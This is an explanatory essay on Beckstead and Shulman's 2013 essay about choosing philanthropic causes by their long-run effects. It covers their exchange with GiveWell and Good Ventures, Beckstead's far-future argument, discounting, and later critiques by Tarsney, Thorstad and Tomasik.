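# Nick Beckstead and Carl Shulman's "A Long-Run Perspective on Strategic Cause Selection and Philanthropy"

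## The philanthropist's question and the foundation the authors described

*A Long-run Perspective on Strategic Cause Selection and Philanthropy* is a short essay that Nick Beckstead and Carl Shulman published on 5 November 2013. Both were active in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. An anonymous philanthropist had asked them what they would do with no financial constraints. They replied that they would run something like a large foundation, choose its areas of work by comparing how much good each could do, and measure that good mainly by its effects on humanity's very distant future. They named immigration reform, forecasting methods, philanthropic infrastructure, catastrophic risks and research integrity as areas to look into first.

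The essay appeared on effective-altruism.com, a site whose domain name dated only from that April, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism*. Beckstead and Shulman wrote that the philanthropist had asked "us", but according to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do with a very large amount of money?*, the question went to Beckstead, who answered it with Shulman's support. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, was well placed to know, since Beckstead was one of its trustees and Shulman one of its research advisors. Neither account gives the philanthropist's name or a sum of money.

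Beckstead was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and had submitted his doctoral dissertation in May. Shulman was a research associate there. In *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), the transcript of a telephone call that August, he also introduced himself as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence.

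Beckstead and Shulman disclosed two connections in the essay. Beckstead sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed three of the organisations they gave as examples of philanthropic infrastructure. Nick Bostrom, whom they cited as a defender of their view of catastrophic risk, directed the institute where they both held posts. They did not mention MIRI, or Beckstead's earlier work at the charity evaluator GiveWell, which Shulman brought up in the comments three days later. Two of the five causes they recommended were therefore fields in which they or their colleagues worked. This is a reason to want the outside review they proposed for themselves, though it does not affect their argument.

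### Some terms

A *cause* is a broad area of work in which a funder can specialise. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, defined it in *GiveWell Labs – Progress in 2013 and Plans for 2014* (2014) as a set of problems or opportunities whose people and organisations tend to deal with one another, and which an evaluator needs overlapping knowledge to judge. On the August call, he had given the example of someone who knows the malaria world and can therefore judge the next malaria project more easily, though that knowledge helps little with a project in open science.

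*Expected value* is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the comments under GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013), Karnofsky compared a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 0.1% chance of saving a million. The expected values are 100 lives and 1,000 lives, so the second option is worth ten times as much if only expected value matters.

*Flow-through effects* are the indirect later effects of an action. For example, if a bednet prevents a case of malaria, the person who stays healthy may go on to earn more and help others. GiveWell thought it conceivable that such effects outweigh the direct ones. They are hard to capture in *quality-adjusted life-years*, or QALYs, the usual unit of health economics. A QALY is a year of life weighted by the person's health during it, so ten years at half of full health make five QALYs.

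A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of worldwide harm. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. Many writers distinguish the terms because humanity might recover from a global catastrophe, such as a war that killed a billion people. Beckstead and Shulman used both terms for catastrophes that could destroy humanity.

### The foundation

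Beckstead and Shulman granted that their foundation would look much like any other major one, so they described only what would be unusual about it. They would put great effort into choosing the areas with the highest impact. They thought many foundations choose their areas for other reasons and then work hardest at finding good grants within them. If causes differ greatly in how much good a dollar can do, that effort is misplaced, because an excellent grant in a low-impact area may achieve less than an ordinary grant in a high-impact one.

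Beckstead and Shulman would also spend heavily on learning. The foundation would pay for a systematic survey of the opportunities for donors and publish its findings and how it reached them, so that other donors could use or criticize the work. It would describe in detail the promising areas that have funders but nobody able to do the job, so that people with the right abilities could move into them.

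The foundation would measure success by very long-run benefit to humanity, a standard Beckstead had set out in his dissertation. This standard makes the plan distinctive, since a funder who cared only about the next decade could adopt the rest of it.

Finally, they would distrust their own intuitions. As checks, they listed outside review, structured evaluations, records of how their predictions had turned out, and calibration training, which teaches people to match their stated confidence to how often they turn out to be right. They also wanted to draw on experts through anonymous surveys, prediction markets (in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens), and the psychologist Philip Tetlock's methods for training forecasters and combining their estimates.

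These checks only partly fit the measure of success. A foundation can score a prediction that a bill will pass or that a grantee will hire ten researchers within two years, but not one about the state of civilisation in ten thousand years. The checks can show whether the staff have good judgement about the near steps in a plan, but the link from those steps to the distant future has to rest on argument.

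Beckstead and Shulman assumed that the philanthropist was not really asking about setting up a foundation, so they gave most of the essay to the choice of causes. Even there, they did not recommend large commitments. In the short run, they would fund work in the five areas mainly to learn how attractive each was compared with others, while studying many more causes in less depth. If a foundation has a billion dollars to give away, a $5 million inquiry pays for itself if it makes the remaining grants just over half a per cent better on average. Early grants of this kind can be worth making even when they do little good directly, provided that the funder learns from them and is willing to change its plans.

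### GiveWell's version of the idea

GiveWell was already using the phrase "strategic cause selection". Karnofsky (2012), in *Strategic cause selection*, divided the work of a typical foundation into three steps: it picks its causes, its staff consult people in the field and lay out a strategy, and they find and evaluate grantees. He thought foundations did the last two steps reasonably well but picked their causes almost entirely "from the heart". Yet he guessed that the choice of cause explains most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do.

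Karnofsky's post, which Open Philanthropy later republished, provisionally lists what makes a good cause. There should be a large gap between the world as it is and a better world one can describe. The people who would benefit should lack other ways to close the gap, such as buying what they need or pressing a government for it. Few other strong philanthropists should be working on the cause, though it is also a good sign if some are and they are getting excellent results. Beckstead and Shulman started from a time horizon, which Karnofsky's list does not specify.

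GiveWell tried this out in GiveWell Labs, a project in partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its staff began with "shallow" investigations, which each took about twenty hours and two or three expert conversations. For "medium" ones, they spoke to around thirty people over some months. By the autumn they wanted to go deeper. In *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, Karnofsky (2013) announced "learning grants", which Good Ventures would mostly fund and which would not be full GiveWell recommendations. So six weeks before the essay appeared, GiveWell, too, was about to make grants partly to gain information.

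The disagreement was over when to think about the distant future. Beckstead, Shulman and Karnofsky had discussed it on the August call with Robert Wiblin of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley. In *Flow Through Effects Conversation*, Karnofsky agreed that long-run effects were very important but doubted that anyone could estimate them firmly enough to rule out a promising cause. He could recall one broadly similar comparison that had greatly changed his priorities, the finding that direct aid goes much further in poor countries than in rich ones. Reaching that finding had taken statistics, travel and many conversations as well as a calculation. He therefore wanted to leave long-run analysis until last, when GiveWell would know in detail what it was comparing.

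One of the others objected that the analysis could be useful without settling the choice between two causes, since it could provide one strong reason to favour one of them. Karnofsky answered that it would then still belong late in the process. Another participant thought the two inquiries should run side by side, because knowing which changes in science matter most would help GiveWell decide which ones to look for ways to bring about. This seems right, but it depends on long-run analysis giving usable answers early, and nobody on the call could point to much work that had done so. Wiblin thought it more likely than not that a trial would yield few concrete recommendations, but he still wanted somebody to run one.

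### The exchange with Cari Tuna

Two days after the essay appeared, Tuna commented under it that the plan sounded much like what Good Ventures and GiveWell were already attempting, and asked what differences the authors saw. She and her husband, Moskovitz, have since given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS, the university's centre for the study of philanthropy.

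Shulman replied the next day. He agreed that the approaches were quite similar, and said Good Ventures was closer to what he and Beckstead would do than almost any other existing foundation. He wrote that this was to be expected from people who shared so much of their knowledge and their intellectual circle. But compared with GiveWell, he and Beckstead "may care more about protecting the long-term trajectory of civilization". Speaking for himself, he also doubted that a funder who maximised QALYs or similar short-term measures would come very close to maximising what matters in the long term.

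Shulman's other criticism was about the price of information. By then, GiveWell and Good Ventures supplied most of the funding for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that provides insecticide-treated bednets, and part of the case for such grants was what the donors would learn from them. Shulman was not convinced that raising AMF's funding from $15 million to $20 million would teach them nearly as much as spending $5 million directly on gathering information. GiveWell had said that it could not turn money into good staff. He answered that it could buy much of the knowledge, since laboratories would replicate studies for a fee, polling firms would survey experts or donors, and consultants would collect and analyse data. He also wondered why a funder would give a charity enough to employ several people for a year in return for a day of its staff's time. He suggested some reasons,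 including the charity's fear of sharing embarrassing facts and the cost of having produced the information, and noted that any overpayment was small compared with Good Ventures' resources.

Beckstead broadly agreed but had less of an opinion on the grants. He thought Tuna was asking, in part, why anyone should repeat what her foundation was doing. She wrote that she had not meant that. She was surprised the authors had not mentioned that GiveWell Labs was already largely taking their approach and investigating four of their five areas. The paper cited GiveWell three times, for its view of cause choice, as an example of philanthropic infrastructure, and for its explanation of meta-research, but did not mention Labs.

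GiveWell's published work suggests which four she had in mind. Karnofsky's September list of candidates for deep investigation included labour mobility, open science and the history of philanthropy, and GiveWell had also published short studies of several global catastrophic risks. Forecasting was probably the exception. The essay's choice of causes therefore departed less from GiveWell's work than a newcomer might have supposed.

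Tuna also replied to the criticisms. In a passage Shulman quoted on 7 December, she wrote that both organisations cared deeply about the long-term trajectory of civilisation and were doing what they could to pay for information directly. Shulman welcomed this. He added that GiveWell's staff seemed to give the long term less weight than he did, to varying degrees, but that he had never thought GiveWell gave it none.

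By then GiveWell had withdrawn its recommendation of AMF, on 26 November going by Giving What We Can's *Thought the question of the most effective charity was settled?* (2013). According to GiveWell's *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status* (2013), donors had given AMF $10.6 million on GiveWell's advice since late 2011, and AMF had not managed to arrange a distribution large enough to use most of it. Good Ventures had given AMF $1.25 million the previous December, and according to Open Philanthropy's record of the grant, one hope was to learn how a proven programme grows and how a charity coordinates with governments. GiveWell did learn about both, finding that governments could choose among funders and that some had reason to prefer larger ones that asked for less reporting. But it learned this from money AMF already held. GiveWell's staff expected further donations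 on the usual scale to make AMF's negotiations harder, and thought that only something like $30–40 million, enough to supply a whole country, might make them easier. Shulman's extra $5 million would have fallen well short of that, so he looks right on the narrow question of what it would have taught anyone.

Good Ventures was meanwhile paying for some research directly. In November 2013 it gave GiveWell $675,000, chiefly to hire consultants on subjects such as geoengineering, criminal justice reform and family planning, according to the grant record *GiveWell — Research-Related Expenses*. There is no sign that Shulman's comment prompted the grant. GiveWell had been looking for suitable consultants before he posted it, and in September Karnofsky had reported little success in finding them.

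### Early reception

The essay's warmest public endorsement came from 80,000 Hours, which recommended it to anyone with a large budget to spend or influence because it broadly explained the organisation's own views, the authors' judgement deserved to be taken seriously and their arguments were good. 80,000 Hours offered the five causes as possible starting points. One author was on its board and the other advised its research, so the endorsement is better evidence of what people around the authors believed than of what outsiders thought of the essay.

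On LessWrong, a discussion forum that many effective altruists read, Pablo posted a link to the essay with its opening paragraph. The post drew three comments. One reader was glad to discover effective-altruism.com and asked whether the philanthropist had approached the two authors or the whole site. Commenters concluded that the exchange with Tuna seemed to show that Beckstead and Shulman were speaking for themselves.

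## The argument from a long future to the choice of causes

Beckstead and Shulman defended their focus on the very long run in five steps:

1. Humanity has a reasonable chance of surviving for a very long time, growing very large or reaching a very high quality of life.
2. So, judged impartially, almost all the good that people can do comes from influencing the very long run.
3. The long run may depend heavily on how humanity handles the main challenges and opportunities of the next hundred years or so, especially those that new technology brings.
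4. A donor, particularly a rich one, could make a small but significant difference to how well humanity handles them.
5. The donor could prepare for specific challenges, such as nuclear weapons or synthetic biology, or build up humanity's general ability to cope, for example through economic growth, political coordination or education.

Beckstead and Shulman considered several possible futures in the first step of their argument, rather than relying on one forecast. Industrial civilisation might last roughly another 10,000 years, as long as agriculture has. Life on Earth might last up to a billion years, and people might settle other parts of space.

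Step two follows from step one only if people can influence the long future, which the essay does not assert until steps three and four. A distant galaxy full of happy people would be immensely valuable, but if nobody on Earth can affect it, it adds nothing to the good that people on Earth can do. The same is true of a long future that nobody can influence.

### Beckstead's dissertation

Beckstead had put the argument in a better order in his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). His main thesis is that what matters most for the world, in expectation, is doing what is best for the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He based it on two claims, that the expected value of the future is astronomically great and that some actions can be expected to shape its path in "not-ridiculously-small"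 ways, for which making the future one millionth better would be enough.

To estimate the size of the future, he argued that it would be overconfident to give humanity less than a 1% chance of lasting another billion years. If it lasts that long, he gave it at least a 1% chance of spreading to other stars and surviving for 100 trillion years, until the last stars burn out. Multiplying the two probabilities by 100 trillion years gives 10 billion expected years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years, which he counted as at least a hundred times better than making the present century go twice as well.

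Nearly all of this comes from the one-in-ten-thousand chance of settling the stars. Without that possibility, a 1% chance of lasting a billion years gives 10 million expected years, and the same cut in risk adds only ten expected years. Doubling the value of the present century would then do ten times as much good as the cut.

The calculation also needs four assumptions about value:

- Period Independence: how much a good period adds to history does not depend on what happens in other periods.
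- Additionality: a period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one.
- Temporal Impartiality: a period's value does not depend on when it occurs.
- Risk Neutrality: an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

To support Period Independence, Beckstead imagined world leaders who decide to build an asteroid defence for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that another people, vast numbers of whom had wonderful lives, planted life on Earth and are now out of reach. If additional good periods mattered less after many others, the leaders should now care less about asteroids, which Beckstead found unreasonable.

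Additionality conflicts with strict *person-affecting views*, on which creating a happy person is not good in itself, because nobody would have missed out otherwise. Beckstead replied that on such views human extinction hardly matters, apart from its effects on people who already exist. In a later post for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, he tried to make the argument without Additionality. He used a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a community uses up its resources, gains slightly for two centuries and leaves many later centuries much worse off. The choice also changes who is born, so nobody in those later centuries is worse off than they would have been, yet the choice still seems bad. If the quality of future lives matters in proportion to the number of people, a lasting improvement for a huge population outweighs short-term benefits. This version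 might give no weight to preventing extinction, so a donor who relied on it could lose much of the case for work on catastrophic risk.

Beckstead had the most trouble with Risk Neutrality. The simplest theories that support his thesis also imply that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He called this *fanaticism*. He argued that rejecting it conflicts with other principles that seem obvious, and he had no solution.

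Beckstead thought that most thoughtful people gave the thesis too little credence, though he did not claim great confidence in it himself. In Muehlhauser's interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, he said he wished he had written more about how altruists should act if they accepted it, the question the essay takes up. He also thought that someone who mostly believed the thesis might still have reason not to put too much effort into a single concern.

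### A worked example

An invented example shows how the argument can work even with a much shorter future. Suppose that 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years, and humanity lasts another 10,000 years. About 100 million people are born each year, so a trillion are still to come. Cutting the risk of imminent extinction by one in a million is then worth a million lives in expectation. Suppose the cut costs $1 billion. A health charity that saves a life for $5,000 would save 200,000 people with the same money, so the cut in risk does five times as much good.

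If the risk of extinction stays at 1% a year, the expected future shrinks to about 100 years, or 10 billion lives, and the cut saves only 10,000 of them in expectation. The charity then does twenty times as much good as the cut. The two do equal good when the yearly risk is about 0.05%, or roughly 5% a century.

This comparison assumes a price for reducing the risk. If $1 billion reduced it by only one in ten million, the charity would do more good than the reduction in risk, even in the 10,000-year future.

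### Discounting

A constant yearly risk shrinks the value of the future in the same way as a discount rate. An economist commenting under the essay was disappointed that it did not discuss discount rates. Beckstead pointed to a passage in his dissertation that uses another of Parfit's examples. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier injury counts more than a hundred times as much as the later one, though the injuries are identical. The economist was not persuaded, and worried much more about real children with glass in their feet now than about hypothetical children who would live in a richer society with good shoes.

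Beckstead distinguished pure discounting, which means caring less about the same certain benefit because it comes later, from using a discount rate as a shortcut in calculations. He set the pure rate at 0% but was willing to use the shortcut, because early benefits can compound, later people may be richer and expected benefits may never arrive. The economist then agreed to reject pure discounting, but argued that helping the very poor today should still come first because the average person could easily be twice as wealthy in 50 years.

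This is a good reason to give a dollar to a poor person now rather than to a richer person later, but a much weaker reason to neglect extinction, since a rich person's life is worth no less than a poor person's.

Beckstead also doubted that a constant discount rate makes sense over very long periods. Steady percentage growth for a million years is hard to reconcile with physical limits on resources. He also cited the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that uncertainty about the right rate makes the effective rate fall over time.

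Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A dollar due in one year is worth about 99 cents today at 1% and 95 cents at 5%. The average is 97 cents, which corresponds to a rate near 3%. Over 500 years, the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the effective rate falls to about 1.1% a year. A benefit of $1 million due in 500 years is worth about $3,450 today by this calculation, but only 38 cents at a constant 3%.

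Weitzman's argument lowers the discount rate only to the lowest rate that has some chance of being right. If that is 1%, a trillion lives saved 3,000 years from now count for about a tenth of one life today. Beckstead therefore needs some chance that the right rate is close to zero. Limits to growth make this more plausible, because they mean we can't expect people to keep getting richer.

### Persistent risk and fading influence

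Even for someone who rejects pure discounting, saving humanity this century achieves much less if it dies out in the next. Beckstead replied that if a long future is possible, humanity must be able to reach a state in which the risk of extinction per century is extremely small. Better political institutions might bring this about, or settlements on many planets might, since a single disaster would be unlikely to destroy them all.

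Philosophers use the term *time of perils* hypothesis for the idea that danger is high now but will later fall. The case for spending on extinction risk depends on both parts of this idea, because there must be enough risk now for a donor to reduce, and the benefit will last only if the risk is low enough later.

*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) models how such benefits fade. *Longtermism* is the later name for views like Beckstead's. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on health programmes in poor countries, which would yield about 10,000 QALYs, with spending it on work on existential risk, which would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. The benefit of the work on existential risk lasts until some event cancels it: humanity dies out anyway, or another civilisation arises that would have taken humanity's place. If such events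 happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the benefit still matters after t years is e^(−rt).

Tarsney chose a figure for the effect of the $1 million that he thought was almost certainly far too low. He assumed that if all of humanity worked only on its survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving by one percentage point. The $1 million would buy two trillionths of that labour, and so raise the chance by two in a hundred trillion.

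Even so, the existential risk work is the better choice if people settle the stars and r is below about 0.0135% a year, which is one cancelling event every 7,400 years. If people never leave the solar system, r must be below about one in 83 million a year. These limits depend heavily on the starting figure. If $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system comes to support a hundred times as much value as it does today, the existential risk work is still better with r as high as about 0.6% a year, even if people never settle the stars.

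Tarsney's comparisons also show how uncertain the price in the worked example is. If the future holds a trillion lives and results are proportional to spending, his low figure implies that $1 billion saves 20 lives, while an estimate he cites from 80,000 Hours implies 100 million. He advised against taking any of these numbers too seriously.

Uncertainty about r strengthens the case for the long-run view, for the same mathematical reason that uncertainty about discount rates does. In the worked example, suppose extinction risk has a one-in-five chance of almost vanishing once the present danger has passed, and otherwise stays at 1% a year. The cut in risk is then worth 208,000 lives, slightly more than the charity saves. To favour the charity with confidence, a donor would have to be fairly sure that the danger will not pass, which seems hard to justify.

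Tarsney did the same with much smaller probabilities. He assigned a one-in-a-thousand chance to settlement of the stars and, if that happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance to an r of at most one in a million. This was enough to make the existential risk work at least 47 times as good as the health programmes. But this result depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, so it faces the problem of fanaticism that Beckstead had left unsolved. A donor who thinks the one-in-five chance reasonable has less reason to worry about fanaticism, although the chance that the money itself prevents extinction is still only one in a million.

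It is also hard to know which actions have lasting effects. Tarsney knew of no set of forecasts that looked more than a century ahead. In Tetlock's studies, the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance within about five years but stayed above it. Poor foresight counts most against projects that need a detailed picture of the distant future. Beckstead found reducing existential risk attractive partly because it can work even if people know very little about the distant future.

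### Between causes and within them

Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, asked how many decisions the argument covers. He granted that it covers one, the US Congress's decision to fund the Spaceguard Survey. Since the 1990s, the survey has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. Using a low estimate of 10 trillion future lives, Thorstad put the survey's cost at about $7 per future life saved.

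His figures do not support that result. He puts the rate at one such impact every 6,000 centuries and the chance that an undetected impact causes extinction at one in a million. Over a century, that comes to about 1,700 lives saved at about $42,000 each, more than the several thousand dollars per life he gives for the best short-term charities. With a hundred times as many future lives, the cost falls to about $420, so the survey can still save lives more cheaply than those charities, but only if there will be more future lives than he assumed in the estimate he called conservative.

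Thorstad thought most decisions are less favourable to the long-run view than this one. Very large lasting effects may be so improbable that they add little to an option's expected value. The evidence about distant effects may be so thin that the possible benefits and harms roughly cancel. And people may not have thought of the options that would do the most for the distant future.

In the talk of the same title, Thorstad cites the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam as evidence that effects often fade. Researchers found that, several decades later, heavily and lightly bombed cities did not differ significantly in population or poverty. Some effects last. For example, the slave trade seems to have reduced trust in the parts of Africa it hit hardest, but its immediate harm was at least comparably large.

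Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had already offered donors an answer to this kind of doubt in 2021. They argued that a dollar given to asteroid monitoring does more good in the long run than a dollar given to the best global health charity does in the short run. If they are right, a donor who can fund asteroid monitoring need not worry that most other projects have no lasting effect. Thorstad largely accepted the conclusion for this case, saying the argument probably holds for a philanthropist who is free to choose any cause. Beckstead and Shulman were writing for such a philanthropist. But the asteroid example cannot show that immigration reform or better forecasting would do as well, so each needs its own evidence that the effects would last.

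Thorstad was more doubtful about choices within a cause, such as public health. Beckstead and Shulman's view is fairly close to his, since they thought the long run was significant in choosing between causes and less so in choosing within them. They did not explain why, but a likely reason is that projects in the same cause tend to affect the future in the same way. If one bednet charity prevents twice as many deaths per dollar as another, its later effects are probably about twice as large too, so counting deaths prevented ranks them correctly. But the same count would put asteroid tracking near the bottom of any list, because a large impact in the next few years is very unlikely. A foundation could therefore use long-run reasoning to choose its causes and let its specialists compare grants by ordinary measures.

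The rule has exceptions. In his dissertation, Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country may have much larger later effects than saving one in a poor country. This compares long-run effects within health, and Thorstad names Beckstead among those who extend the argument to such decisions.

### Humanity and other beings

One reader asked why the essay considered outcomes for "humanity" and not for all beings that can suffer. Beckstead and Shulman replied that many animals, artificial intelligence programs and extraterrestrial species could matter morally, and that how much they matter depends on their characteristics, not on their species as such. They had used "humanity" interchangeably with "civilization", by which they meant one that humans happen to be steering at present. Beckstead's dissertation also counts any valuable successors as part of humanity.

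Animals can therefore matter in principle and still have little effect on the choice of causes. In the dissertation, Beckstead wrote that reducing suffering on factory farms would be extremely important by ordinary standards that do not favour humans. But he believed it would do very little to shape the far future, so he had come to rank it much lower relative to other work. That ranking depends on an empirical guess about long-term effects. Beckstead himself thought that small changes in moral values might persist and make the whole future better, and a lasting change in how people treat animals could be one of them.

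Animal welfare also affects how much a long future is worth. If civilisation keeps causing animals great suffering, its survival is less valuable than we would estimate by counting only human lives. Tarsney noted that one could argue that future civilisation will be good or bad for animals overall, and left the question out of his model for simplicity.

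## General progress, specific catastrophes and how to weigh them

Beckstead and Shulman thought their view would lead a donor to weigh different kinds of general progress differently, take threats to humanity's survival extremely seriously, and care much more about a permanent collapse of civilisation than about one followed by recovery.

Beckstead and Shulman expected a donor with a short-run focus to put much more emphasis on QALYs and log incomes. The logarithm of income is a common measure of wellbeing because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person. In log terms, adding $1,000 a year to an income of $1,000 counts as much as adding $50,000 to an income of $50,000. Giving the $1,000 to the person on $50,000 instead would raise total income by the same amount, but the gain in log income would be about 35 times smaller.

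Beckstead and Shulman suspected that QALYs and increases in log income are cheapest to buy in developing countries, through public health or more open migration. Because they were considering the long run, they gave more weight to economic output and good institutions, which affect how well humanity copes with later challenges. They expected this to narrow the gap between the two kinds of work, but didn't say which would be better. A country can become richer or healthier without getting better at noticing new dangers, and they put an especially high value on better forecasting and on getting scientific knowledge to policymakers.

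Beckstead and Shulman did not use the term "flow-through effects", but their comparison depends on such effects, since they valued growth and good government mainly for their later consequences. They did not say how much economic output is worth a QALY, so a donor could accept their reasoning and still not know whether to fund a vaccine or a civil service college.

### Shulman's list of proxies

In December 2013, five weeks after the essay, Shulman listed measures that might serve as proxies for long-run effects and asked readers to suggest more. His list included total GDP, population, income per person, schooling and test scores, healthy life expectancy, peace between countries, the quality of institutions, the environment, technology and science.

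Many of these measures rise together, but raising one may not raise the others. People in richer countries tend to live longer and get more schooling, for example, but a donor who builds schools may add years of schooling without adding much learning.

It can also be unclear whether increases in wealth, technology or lifespan are good. As total GDP grows, protection with a fixed cost becomes easier to afford. An asteroid defence that costs $10 billion takes 1% of a $1 trillion economy, but only 0.1% of a $10 trillion one. But growth also makes fixed-cost weapons programmes easier to afford, which makes some harms more likely. Technology increases wealth and people's ability to solve problems, but it also brings dangerous inventions sooner, perhaps before institutions are ready for them. Shulman thought the net effect of general technological progress was ambiguous. Longer lives also have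 uncertain effects. Older populations seem to be less violent, but their members tend to hold the views of earlier periods, which is a drawback if morality is improving across generations.

In 2018 Shulman estimated that saving a drowning child 10,000 years ago would have indirectly led to hundreds of additional human lives by today. The world's population was tiny then, so one more person was a much larger share of the people whose work and ideas slowly improved technology. Better technology later supported more people, who improved it further.

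He also warned that faster growth carries over fairly easily from one period to the next, but attempts to shape the character of a future society tend to lose their influence. Someone in the ancient world could have sped up farming much more reliably than they could have made people in the twenty-first century kinder.

### The August 2013 call

On the call with Karnofsky, Wiblin, Christiano and Beckstead, Shulman had already raised the problem of choosing a measure. According to the transcript, *Flow Through Effects Conversation*, he thought there were at least a dozen plausible measures. His example was India and Pakistan, which can afford nuclear weapons because of their size but still have a lot of poverty and instability. One might therefore try to raise incomes per person in poor countries instead of world GDP, though that would also increase those countries' capacity for destruction.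 He noticed that interventions which look extraordinary on one measure often make another worse, and thought this might be part of the reason people had not widely adopted them.

Karnofsky said GiveWell was having the same debate about total income and log income. He expected it to end in "giant judgement calls" that donors would make differently. GiveWell had also looked into whether parents have fewer children when fewer children die, which affects how much a bednet adds to the population, but he found the studies too weak to settle the question.

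Karnofsky wanted to be confident that one cause was even 1.5 times better than another, and this mattered more to him than whether a rough calculation put the difference at ten or a thousand times. Long-run comparisons rarely gave him that confidence, so he wanted to leave them until last. One participant suggested that GiveWell study how lower infant mortality would change a country over 50, 100 or 1,000 years, instead of refining its estimate of deaths prevented per dollar. Karnofsky agreed that the question was important, but thought GiveWell would learn more from an hour spent finding out which causes already had plenty of funders.

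Another participant suggested that long-run reasoning could quickly rule out factory farming as a cause, since helping animals does not empower the people who will shape the next century. Karnofsky guessed the same, but he would not "close the book" on the cause. He said that many of the people who had done most for the distant future had simply done something useful very well, with results that nobody foresaw. He compared donors to scientists, who may do better to pick a problem they can make progress on than to guess which problem will matter most in a thousand years. Wiblin disagreed, because he thought the choice of question mattered more and that a lot of medical research went into diseases that kill few people. Karnofsky replied that curing a minor disease often produces insights that help with others.

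He made the historical argument again in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014). He accepted that most of a donor's impact may fall on future generations, but he did not accept that this makes preventing catastrophes the best cause. He argued that people who took solid opportunities to do good have a far better record than people who acted on uncertain arguments about the far future.

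The economist Robin Hanson commented that saving money for later was also a robust strategy. Karnofsky answered that it would be very hard to write rules for spending the money a century later that he could trust to reflect his values.

The comparison of track records is weaker than it looks. People remember the steam engine and forget the many useful inventions that had no great consequences. Very few people have tried to plan for the distant future, so a shortage of successes is not strong evidence that such planning fails. Karnofsky's point about learning is more persuasive. A donor who funds bednets can soon find out whether people sleep under them and use that to improve later grants.

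In *Making Sense of Long-Term Indirect Effects*, Wiblin (2016) argued that these effects are very important and very hard to estimate. He did not claim to have solved the problem, but he favoured targeted work on existential risk, along with promoting peace and wisdom.

### Whether indirect effects narrow the gaps between charities

A week before the essay appeared, Brian Tomasik drafted an argument that indirect effects make charities more alike. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), he began with the difficulty of knowing whether an action is good. Seat belts save lives, but the people they save eat more animals. Then again, safer driving may lead to more parking lots, which leave less room for wild animals to live and suffer. Each new consideration can reverse the conclusion, so he thought it arbitrary to count only the most obvious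 effects.

Tomasik's answer was to look for work that helps in many possible futures, such as cooperation, better institutions and careful thought about ethics. Many charities contribute to these things by accident. In 2008 he asked staff at what is now MIRI what they were doing that was so important, and they told him about mathematics, philosophy and cognitive science. At first he concluded that their work might not matter much, but he later decided that similar work by other academics mattered more than he had realised.

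Suppose one charity does 1,000 units of good directly and another does one unit. If each also does 100 units by contributing to general knowledge and cooperation, the totals are 1,100 and 101. The indirect benefits reduce the first charity's advantage from a thousandfold to about elevenfold.

But this works only if the indirect benefits are about the same size. If they vary as much as the direct ones, they could widen the gap or reverse the order. Tomasik accepted that some charities probably do harm, and that studying how to reduce future suffering is probably many times more important than studying dung beetles. He doubted only that the difference was many orders of magnitude. His argument is a good reason to distrust enormous ratios, but a donor can still do much more good by choosing a cause that is eleven times better.

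### Broad and targeted approaches

In the last of the essay's five steps, a donor chooses between preparing for particular challenges and building humanity's general ability to cope. Beckstead drew this distinction in his dissertation. According to the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, he described broad work as relying on unforeseeable ripple effects and targeted work as aiming at more specific effects. He compared the two in a July 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*.

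Tomasik's essay quotes several of the slides. Beckstead suggested four general aims: better coordination, more capable individuals, better motives and better access to information. In his interview with Muehlhauser that week, he explained that the outcome of a challenge sometimes depends on a few people, such as the heads of state and the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. These people are often hard to identify in advance, but if people in general become wiser and better informed, those who end up in charge probably will too.

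Beckstead compared targeted work on future problems to helping a distant country that one cannot visit, without talking to anyone who has been there recently. In his dissertation he had imagined someone in 1500 who wanted to help humanity build telephones. That person could hardly have worked on telephones directly, but could have supported learning in general. Climate change is different, because people alive now have to act to protect those alive in a century. Beckstead thought it less clear that risks from future technology required early action.

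Broad work can also backfire, because more capable and better-informed people can do more damage, though Beckstead thought better coordination and motives might carry less of this risk. He considered faster economic growth very likely to be good, partly because the economist Benjamin Friedman had argued that rising living standards tend to make societies more tolerant and democratic. Tomasik accepted that growth has these effects but did not think anyone had shown that they outpace the dangers growth speeds up. Whether they do seems to be the main thing a donor would need to know before funding growth for the sake of the distant future, and neither Beckstead nor Tomasik had an estimate.

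Beckstead concluded that broad approaches looked more reliably good, but that some targeted ones might do far more good if carried out well. He was unsure how a donor should balance the two. To find out, he wanted historians to study how civilisation had coped with unprecedented challenges and which efforts had helped.

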